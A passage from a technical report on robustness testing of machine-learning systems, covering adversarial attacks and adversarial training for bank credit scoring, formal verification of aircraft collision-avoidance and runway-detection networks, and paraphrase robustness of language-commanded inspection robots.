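AURORA's score is 100 minus the mean of three percentages: how often an attack reaches its target class, how often it changes the answer at all, and how much accuracy the model loses. Averaging over all valid attacks gave the model a score of 65, which the tool labels "robust". Using only the most effective attack for each goal gave the same model a score of 13, "not robust". One of the four attacks found no failures, which raised the average score. A fifth attack that also found none would raise it from 65 to about 72. The 13 is the relevant figure for a bank, because an attacker will use the method that works.

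When Silva and colleagues tested the model with unconstrained attacks, it scored 83 on average and 73 at worst, because AURORA had discounted almost every success that relied on an impossible input. They warn that users who test with unsuitable attacks could wrongly conclude that their model is safe. AURORA checks categories and whole numbers but doesn't yet check relations between fields, so it would accept the customer with a debt ratio of 0.24.

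### Training on impossible customers

An impossible request is worthless as evidence of what a customer can do, but it may still be useful in training. The argument in favour is simple. Let $V(x)$ contain the valid changes to a request and $S(x)$ all changes up to the same size, possible or not. Since $V(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$,

$$\max_{x'\in V(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

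A model that resists everything in $S(x)$ also resists every valid attack. Unconstrained attacks take little compute, have ready-made implementations, and don't require anyone to write down the bank's rules. A bank with little time could train on them and gain protection against realistic attacks as well.

The inequality holds only if the model resists all of $S(x)$, which training never achieves. Training teaches the model to resist the examples that the attack found, and if those all lie in the impossible part of $S(x)$, the model may remain as weak as before on the valid part. Training on customers who will never exist also lowers the model's accuracy. Valid changes may also be larger than the limit. For example, an applicant who finds that nobody checks the stated purpose of a loan can change it completely.

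In 2023, Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a model on unrealistic examples protects it against realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. In some cases it worked as well as training on realistic examples, and in others it helped only a little. They did not test credit scoring, so a bank can't tell from these results how well such training would protect its own model.

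*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for lending. The study tested logistic regression, a plain neural network and a transformer on loans from Lending Club, an American platform for lending between individuals. The attacks could change only the fields that applicants control. Three attacks used gradients, and the fourth put extreme values into fields at random. Training against one gradient attack helped against the other gradient attacks but did little against the random corruption. Training against a mixture of all four gave the most even protection without lowering performance on unaltered loans.

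That is an argument against relying on any single attack, realistic or not. It doesn't settle the dispute, because these attacks are only partly realistic. Niewzwaag and colleagues chose the right fields to change but left out the relations between fields and lenders' checks on what applicants declare.

Nobody seems to defend unrealistic attacks as a final test. Simonetto found that a model's results against them did not reliably predict how it would do against constrained attacks. The reasonable use is in development, where a bank can train with unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, and keep the model if it does better against a separate search that is limited to valid inputs and was not used in training.

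### How strong an attacker to assume

The valid search still leaves open what the attacker knows. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) think researchers badly misjudge this. Some of the team work at companies that fight abuse, including Meta and the security firm Norton, where they see people get past machine-learning systems by guessing and by simple tricks, and seldom by calculation. They also read all 88 papers on attacks and defences that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% evaluated only neural networks and 63% concerned images, so a bank's random forest is far from the typical subject.

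They propose instead to judge a defence by whether it makes an attack cost more than it brings in, since someone with enough resources can break any system. By that standard, much of the overdraft component's protection lies outside the model. The attacker has to hold an account, wait for the history fields to build up, risk prosecution and interpret an answer that may have come from an employee. In their terms, the component is close to an "invisible" system, one whose users cannot tell what the model decided or why.

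Apruzzese and colleagues fairly set out the opposing view that secrecy is a poor defence and that nobody can rule out a capable attacker in future. Carlini and colleagues take this position when they tell testers to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the mechanism. A bank employee can leak a model, and Raff and colleagues note that a data breach is the most likely route to an attack with full knowledge. Simonetto reports that at BGL the labels for new cases arrive late and each new model has to pass a partly manual validation, so the bank could not respond to an attack by retraining quickly.

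The cost of an attack has also changed since 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the main expense was engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks, not the mathematics. Simonetto cites a 2023 experiment in which Nicholas Carlini had a language model devise the attack that broke a published defence. Language models have since become much better at programming, so the 2022 estimate of attack costs is now the most outdated part of the argument.

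I would not treat the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's reach as one question. 

What an attacker knows can change overnight through a leak, but the fields a customer can alter and the relations that must hold between them change only when the bank changes its procedures. This favours a test that assumes the attacker knows a lot about the model but strictly limits changes to the fields. BGL could run its constrained search twice, once with free access to the model's scores and once with only as many attempts as a customer could make before an employee noticed. The difference between the two success rates is the protection that comes from secrecy, which the bank would lose as soon as somebody copied the model.

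## Aircraft systems: proving a property for every input in a region

BGL's retrained model withstood the search that had broken the old one, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no bad request exists. Formal verification can sometimes prove this. A program calculates what a neural network can output over a whole region of inputs, then either proves that a stated property holds everywhere in the region or returns an input that breaks it. Researchers often try the method on aircraft components, where regulators expect more than a good test score.

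### Collision avoidance and runway detection

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version. This version takes seven inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right.

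The original design looked up the answer in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one of five possible previous advisories and one of nine values of the time to lost separation, so it needs only five inputs. It has 300 hidden units in six layers and gives each advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

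A camera-based runway detector finds the runway during an approach so that other software can work out the aircraft's position from the runway's corners. Public images for this task were scarce, so *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset from work at Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and other organisations. Most of its images are synthetic, and the software that generates them also labels the runway corners automatically, using geometry. The dataset also includes some labelled footage of real landings. *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) to a cone of camera positions along the approach and extended it to airports with several runways. Its labels separate images inside the ODD from those in an extended ODD.

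Developers had previously relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters to test collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for a network, because it may give a faulty advisory in an encounter that falls between the simulated ones, and that advisory could turn the aircraft towards the other one.

### What the aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, now in its second issue. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work together with one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center summarise the requirements for a trained model in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Applicants must quantify how well the model generalises beyond its training data, verify the model against written requirements,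 and provide evidence that its behaviour is stable and robust across the entire operational design domain (ODD), including edge and corner cases. Christensen and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite test set covers a large input space.

EASA is basing its future rules on the second issue, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to each field of aviation. Under the proposal, requirements depend on how much authority the system has and how its failure would affect safety, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

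The framework gives applicants only limited guidance on how to define the ODD of a machine-learning component and trace it through to the network, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). This step is difficult, and a proof requires the ODD to be defined numerically.

### Bounds, splits and counterexamples

Suppose a small warning component takes two sensor readings, scaled so that the dangerous region runs from 0 to 1 for each. It must warn everywhere in that region, which means that its output $y$ must be above zero. The network has two hidden units:

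$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2+0.6.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which the ACAS Xu networks also use. It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Interval bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Over the whole region, $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The lowest conceivable output combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which gives $0-1+0.6=-0.4$. For a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the same calculation is

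$$\underline{z}=W^{+}\underline{x}+W^{-}\overline{x}+b,\qquad \overline{z}=W^{+}\overline{x}+W^{-}\underline{x}+b,$$

where underlines and overlines mark the lower and upper ends of the ranges, $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones.

A lower bound of −0.4 doesn't prove that the component always warns, but it doesn't show a failure either, because no input produces −0.4. That value would require $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$ at the same time, but $h_1$ is 0 only when both readings are 0, and $h_2$ is 1 only when $x_1$ is 1. The interval calculation includes this impossible combination because it bounds each unit separately and ignores that both depend on $x_1$.

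The program can recover some of it by cutting the region in two and repeating the calculation on each half:

| Region | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 2.6 |
| $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 2.6 |

Both halves have a lower bound of 0.1, so the component warns for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If the requirement had been $y>0.8$, splitting could not have proved it, because the input $(0,0)$ gives $y=0.6$. The program would have returned that input as a counterexample.

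Splitting on a ReLU instead of an input also works. If $x_1\le x_2$, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at least 0.6. If $x_1>x_2$, then $y=2x_2+0.6$, which is also at least 0.6. These two cases give the exact minimum. But $n$ undecided units can produce up to $2^n$ cases, and Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method will be slow in the worst case.

The leading tools avoid many splits by carrying straight-line bounds through the network instead of plain ranges. Since $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_2$ never exceeds $(x_1-x_2+1)/2$. Substituting this gives $y\ge 0.5x_1+1.5x_2+0.1$, which is at least 0.1 throughout the region, so the proof needs no splits.

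### What the proofs established for ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks and tested them with Reluplex, a solver that splits on ReLUs only when it has to. In practice, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The table counts networks:

| Property | Tested | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
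| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. One particular advisory in one region each | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

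The counterexample to property 8 was an input where the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 led to no repair, because the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable given that the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in the property's wording, which did not allow for this tendency.

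The proofs are also narrower than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4° of straight ahead and nearly head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. This region is about one forty-millionth of the full five-input space. At those speeds the aircraft cover the remaining distance in less than a second, so the proof does not show that the network warned in time. The property also rules out only "clear of conflict", so a network that turned the aircraft the wrong way would still satisfy it. Property 5 specifies the direction of the turn, but only for an intruder 250 to 400 feet away.

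Proving that a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart is a different problem, because each advisory changes the next input. Christensen and colleagues cite later work that proved such properties for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance.

### The verification competition

Reluplex took 2.7 hours on average for each proof of property 1 and 50 hours for property 6. Later progress is easy to follow because tool developers compete every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organisers run each tool on rented computers of equal cost and give it a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

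In 2025, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). These included property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. The next table shows results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on networks of different sizes. The limit for the CIFAR and TinyImageNet rows was 100 seconds per property.

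| Network | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
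| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace, large network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but the people who proposed them had removed the images with an easy proof and almost all those with an easy counterexample. The share of problems solved therefore depends heavily on how the problems were chosen.

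Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the main track had 3,373 properties. α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 of them (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows that the sophisticated tools mainly add proofs. It runs the PGD attack and then calculates straight-line bounds twice, adjusting the lines the second time to tighten the result. It never splits the problem into smaller cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. A company that only wants to find failures can start with an attack, but it needs a verification tool if somebody asks for proofs.

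One of the 2026 benchmarks also gives figures for whole test sets. It uses six convolutional networks trained to make proofs easier, and allows α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. For one CIFAR-10 network and pixel changes of up to 8/255, the tool proved 35.49% of the images safe and gave no answer on another 1.34%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within 1.34 points. But this network classifies only 57.19% of unchanged images correctly, against 93.68% for the RobustBench leader. At 2/255, a wider network classified 85.37% of unchanged images correctly, but the tool gave no answer on 14.33% of all images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 images timed out after a total of about 35 days of computing.

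### Proofs that are wrong

A bug in a verification tool can produce a false proof. The organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know the right answer, so they count a proof as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. One benchmark avoids this problem by using networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, the runner-up that year, reported 12 false proofs and CORA reported 18.

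Rounding also causes problems. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. At least 19 properties therefore had a reported proof and a reported counterexample, but neither tool lost points under the strict rule. When the organisers allowed for a rounding error of one millionth, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its score on that benchmark fell from the highest to zero. NNV has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another.

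In 2026 the organisers changed the rules so that a counterexample can discredit a proof only if it breaks the property exactly on a fixed reference installation. They recorded 94 wrong or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, one for the winner and none for Vibecheck. A manufacturer that submits a proof to a regulator would benefit from having a second tool repeat it. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

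### Why "sees the runway" resists a formula

ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because each input has a physical meaning. For example, an intruder's distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet is a range on one input. The input of a runway detector is an image, and nobody can write down the set of all pixel values that show a runway. Engineers can instead start from one labelled image and check whether the detector still finds the runway after every small change to it.

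Even that needs a formula for "finds". Developers usually measure a detection by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 units and the predicted box matches it except that its bottom edge may be up to one unit too high or too low. The shared area is then 90 to 100 and the predicted area 90 to 110. The total area covered is the predicted area plus the true area minus the shared area, and calculating it with intervals gives a range of 90 to 120. The resulting lower bound for IoU is 90/120, or 0.75, although the real minimum is 0.90. As in the network with two hidden units, this calculation treats connected quantities as independent, so a tool could fail to prove that IoU is always at least 0.8, even though it is.

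At Airbus and ONERA, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues developed interval bounds specifically for IoU (*Verification for Object Detection*, 2024). They tested the bounds on runway detection during landing and on handwritten digits, and report better accuracy and stability than with a plain interval baseline. Their method addresses the loose bounds, but not whether IoU is the right requirement.

For a landing aircraft, a high IoU may not be enough. If the predicted box cuts off the bottom tenth of the true one, the IoU is still 0.90, but the box misses the near end of the runway and two of its four corners. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), the position estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. The paper therefore also requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box. A 12-by-12-unit box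 around the runway meets that requirement, though its IoU is only 0.69. Containment is simple to state as four inequalities, one for each edge. The paper supports it with conformal prediction, the statistical method that Chen and Zeng used on Renault's welds, rather than a proof.

The regions around an image are also very small compared with an ODD. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the property to prove is that an indoor robot's classifier gives the right answer when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples for five, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Renault's written conditions allow a part to shift by 5 mm, roughly 500 times as far. The approach cone in *LARD 2.0* covers a far wider range of views, and proofs about tiny changes to single images would leave almost all of it uncovered.

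Researchers have partly got round this by putting an image generator in front of the network. In a VNN-COMP benchmark for aircraft taxiing, the generator draws the camera's view from four numbers: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. The verification tool treats the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs. The property is that the steering command stays within a set margin of a simpler model's output. α,β-CROWN proved it in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other. A similar benchmark checks the estimated distance to a vehicle ahead, using combined networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 9 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in the other 12.

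These are the closest results to obstacle detection, and they cover every view that the generator can draw within the stated limits. A proof about the combined network cannot show whether a real camera would produce the same views, a question the Bosch researchers also faced with their generated cars.

### Components with few inputs

Supporters of formal verification can reply that cameras are the wrong place to judge it. Many industrial components have a few inputs with physical units and known limits, and for these a proof can cover a large part of the ODD. Property 7 covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and the full speed ranges for one ACAS Xu network, and current tools can settle it in under two minutes. The Collins Aerospace networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings are larger, but six tools settled all 62 of their properties in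 2025. Some of these properties are rules an engineer would write anyway, such as a required range for the estimate under given readings.

Christensen and colleagues go further with a design for HCAS and VCAS called a Safety Net. It treats the original table as the specification, so an advisory is correct if it matches the table. The engineer trains a network to imitate the table, runs it on every entry and stores the entries it gets wrong in a small lookup table. In use, the system checks the lookup table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there. The combination reproduces the original table exactly, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger lookup table.

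The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units. The networks matched at least 97% of the original table's entries. The complete system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. It fits in the memory of current aircraft computers, some of which have 512 MB.

Checking every table entry guarantees nothing about inputs between the entries. An earlier Safety Net study proved agreement over 304,000 continuous boxes of inputs, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to loss of separation. The work required by both approaches also grows with the number of inputs, and the tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those for HCAS and VCAS. The Safety Net will also reproduce any bad advisory in the original table.

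## A language-commanded inspection robot: testing when inputs are sentences

An engineer can list the range of every input to a collision-avoidance network, and even a runway image has a fixed number of pixels, but there is no such list for a robot that takes orders in everyday language. HVM Catapult published a test of such a robot in 2026, in addition to the fabric and bolt inspections covered in the section on Valeo.

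The system joins a mobile robot to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that can turn a sentence into instructions for a machine. Users enter commands through a web page and the robot inspects a site remotely, for example in construction, rail or agriculture. The MTC, one of the network's centres, gave it four scores:

| Test | Score | Testers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output for valid commands | 88% | Monitor: generally predictable, but not reliable enough for safety-critical production |
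| Repeatable responses under varied conditions | 65% | Address: unchecked errors could damage assets or endanger people |
| Unclear or linguistically varied wording | 17% | Address: operators need clear guidelines, and dialect or faulty grammar will probably cause failures |
| Safe rejection of invalid or nonsensical input | 81% | Monitor: the robot may occasionally act when it should not |

The testers want an operator to supervise or approve every command until the system improves. They set a target of more than 95% for both consistency and rejection.

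Even the 88% success rate is low for a job that takes several commands. If ten valid commands each succeed independently 88% of the time, all ten succeed in only about 28% of inspection rounds.

The published account does not identify the LLM or the robot, or give the number of commands, the number of repeats or the criterion for a correct response. The 88% could therefore be 7 commands out of 8 or 88 out of 100. The account also leaves unclear whether the robot moved or the testers only read the LLM's output. The recommendations mention a 35% error rate on valid commands, although the first score implies 12%. The 35% matches the consistency test, so the system may have done worse on valid commands once the testers varied the conditions, which would make the 88% optimistic.

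### Why the image tests do not carry over

The small pixel changes in RobustBench don't alter an image's correct label, but sentences have no comparable small change. "Inspect the left rail" and "inspect the right rail" differ by one word but require different actions, while "could you take a look at the rail on the left?" requires the same action as the first but shares few of its words. Gradient steps also don't help much, because no sentence lies partway between "left" and "right".

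Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, built a distance especially for robot commands. It combines the similarity of the important words, $S_K$, with the similarity of the grammar, $S_T$:

$$S_K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos\big(e(o_i),e(p_j)\big),\qquad S_T=1-\frac{\mathrm{TED}}{|T_O|+|T_P|},\qquad \mathrm{PD}=1-\tfrac12(S_K+S_T).$$

Here $o_i$ and $p_j$ are the content words of the original and the paraphrase, and $e$ turns a word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. TED is the number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, and $|T_O|$ and $|T_P|$ are the sizes of the trees. The distance from "turn on the stove" is 0.06 when "carefully" is added, 0.36 for "turn on the range" and 0.65 for "is the range hot yet?" The corresponding success rates were 90.8%, 71.8% and 33.2%.

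The distance predicts difficulty quite well, but a tester can't use it to define a perturbation set. The commands "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the plate on the stove" have identical grammar, so $S_T=1$. If the similarity of "bowl" and "plate" is 0.6, then $S_K=(1+0.6+1)/3\approx0.87$ and the distance is 0.07. Any limit loose enough to allow "turn on the range" would also allow a command to move the wrong object.

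Somebody has to check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original command, and the checkers sometimes disagree. Kim and colleagues had an LLM write and verify 4,092 paraphrases of ten commands, then asked 15 people about a sample of 205. A majority accepted 204, but only 183 were accepted by at least 12 people. The paraphrases people doubted were mostly indirect, such as "the stove is still off", which the benchmark counts as an order to turn the stove on. A robot that acts on such remarks could be dangerous on a building site.

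Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found a larger problem. One of them reviewed 240 paraphrases that an LLM judge had passed, and rejected 78 (32%) because they changed the task. Excluding these barely changed the average losses, but a worst-case measure is more sensitive to such errors. If 32% of paraphrases are faulty, a random set of ten contains at least one about 98% of the time, and the worst result may come from a faulty paraphrase.

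The same instruction can also produce different results from one run to the next. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of people instructing a robot through an LLM, six participants reported that similar prompts produced different plans. One succeeded on the first trial, then failed on the next two with what seemed to the participant to be the same prompts. Results can vary even when a robot model has no deliberate randomness. Li and colleagues ran one such model twice from the same 500 starting positions, and the outcomes differed in about 4% of episodes. They attribute this to rounding differences under varying computer load.

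For some commands there is no correct action to test against. In a test of 50 commands, the voice-controlled industrial robot in *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) twice moved the wrong way when told to go "back the other way". The right response to an unclear order may be a question. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), an LLM sorted 90 commands by intent, and every one it got wrong was highly ambiguous. That system asks the user to clarify such commands instead of carrying them out. The MTC's 17% is therefore hard to interpret, because either the robot guessed badly or it asked questions and the testers gave no credit for them.

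### The worst wording, the worst run and the worst outcome

The formula for $R_{\text{pert}}$ needs two changes to fit sentences. Write $c$ for what the operator wants, $P(c)$ for a checked set of sentences that ask for it, and $\ell$ for the cost of what the robot then does:

$$R_{\text{para}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_{s\in P(c)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs}}\big[\ell(f(s),c)\big]\Big].$$

The set of paraphrases replaces the set of pixel changes, and the inner average covers repeated runs of the same sentence. Without that average, one unlucky run would make a sentence look bad even if the robot usually follows it correctly.

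Suppose a command succeeds on 90% of its paraphrases. The chance that ten independently chosen paraphrases all succeed is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With 50 paraphrases, it is about 0.5%. A worst-of-$k$ result therefore can't be interpreted without knowing $k$, and two suppliers' results can be compared only if they used the same number of paraphrases from the same source.

The calculation also assumes that failures are spread evenly over commands. If one command in ten fails however the operator words it and the rest never fail, the average success rate is again 90%, but 90% of commands succeed on all ten paraphrases. An engineer can then remove the bad commands from the operator's list, which wouldn't solve the problem if every command sometimes failed. To tell which case applies, the engineer needs results broken down by command.

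The worst score may be partly due to chance, as with Bosch's rare subgroups. If all ten paraphrases truly work 90% of the time and the tester runs each one ten times, at least one will score 70% or lower in about half of such tests. The tester should therefore rerun the lowest-scoring paraphrase.

To measure reliability over repeated runs of one task, researchers use $\text{pass}^k$, the probability that $k$ runs all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, $\text{pass}^k$ equals $p^k$ only when the runs are independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the usual estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with 8 successes in 10 runs. Only one of the 45 groups of eight runs excludes both failures, so the estimate of $\text{pass}^8$ is 2.2%.

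If the true success rate is 80%, eight independent runs all succeed 16.8% of the time, not the 2.2% estimated in that example. The estimate is right on average but very noisy when $k$ is close to $n$. With 9 successes it would be 20%, and with 7 it would be zero. A tester needs far more than ten runs to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row reliably.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports the share of tasks that succeed on every run, and separates the rest into those that sometimes succeed and those that never do. As with the stable weld classifiers, consistent results can be wrong. An agent that always fails a task has a consistent outcome under the definition in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). If the MTC's 65% measured agreement between runs, some of the agreeing runs may have been wrong.

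To identify the worst physical outcome, a test needs to score how bad each kind of failure is, as Renault's matrix does for weld verdicts. Visiting the wrong bridge pier wastes time, but driving onto a live railway track could kill someone. A success rate leaves out this difference, and any damage the robot does before it succeeds. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had three experts grade 908 runs that an automatic check had passed. In some of them, the robot had collided with objects, moved unstably or dropped things repeatedly before reaching the goal. A test for an inspection robot should therefore record everything the robot touches and how close it comes to people.

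### What robots lose when the wording changes

Most recent measurements are of vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction and directly output arm movements. The MTC's robot works differently, so these measurements are only a rough guide to it. The standard test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Developers usually train a model on one fixed sentence per task and test it on the same sentence.

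Kim and colleagues kept the scene fixed and changed only the sentence. The results for five of their seven models, in per cent of tasks completed:

| Model | Original ten commands | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9 | 64.7 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 |

The first and last models score almost the same on the original commands but differ by 30 points on the paraphrases. Renaming an object, such as calling the stove a range, hurt performance the most. In 80% to 96% of failures, the arm followed a clearly different path from the successful runs, as if it were doing another task. For an inspection robot, the equivalent would be driving to the wrong place, which is worse than stopping short of the right one.

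*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same paraphrases on six models and got nearly the same scores for the two models that both studies tested. The six scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on standard wording but between 51.2% and 82.2% on paraphrases. The "industrial" in the title refers to the companies that released the models, and the tasks are LIBERO's. The models ranked differently on a second set of reworded instructions, with one falling from second place to fifth. The size of the loss also depends on the paraphrases. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points on Kim's, but only 10.4 on those of Li and colleagues, which kept the names of the objects.

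Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a robot succeeds. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". For another model, π0, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points. They also showed 37 people, aged 11 to 85, videos of the tasks and asked how they would request them. π0 completed 23.0% of tasks with these phrases and 24.5% with deliberately convoluted ones from an LLM, so ordinary speech was about as hard for the model as wording designed to be difficult. It completed 36.1% with the standard commands, though there were only 12 of these.

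A model may lose little performance under paraphrase because it ignores the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that VLA models tend to do this, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports unchanged outputs even when the instruction was garbled. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing changed the success of a model called ACT by less than 1%, compared with 19% to 24% for π0.5. The paper suggests that ACT may ignore language altogether.

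Li and colleagues checked for this by giving the robot the instruction for a different task and counting how often it still completed the original one. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the original object 96% of the time after being given the wrong name, because the scene alone showed which object to fetch. On a group in which all ten tasks share one scene, it never did the original task. A tester could run the same check on an inspection robot by telling it to go to the second pier and seeing whether it still goes to the first as usual.

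Testing only how a robot parses commands can miss faults in how it carries them out. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which replacing one internal signal during a paraphrased command with the signal from the original command raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. The language part had preserved the command's meaning, but the part that produces movements had mishandled it.

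### Narrowing the input or widening the training

Training on varied wording worked best in these studies. The original OpenVLA model scored 85.6% on standard wording and 47.6% on paraphrases. After Li and colleagues retrained it on 210 phrasings of its ten tasks, its score no longer dropped on paraphrases, including ones it had not seen. A copy given the same extra training on the original sentences still lost 32 points. The retrained model still failed when given the wrong instruction, so it had not learned to ignore language. However, an LLM wrote all of these phrasings, and none of the tests used real hardware.

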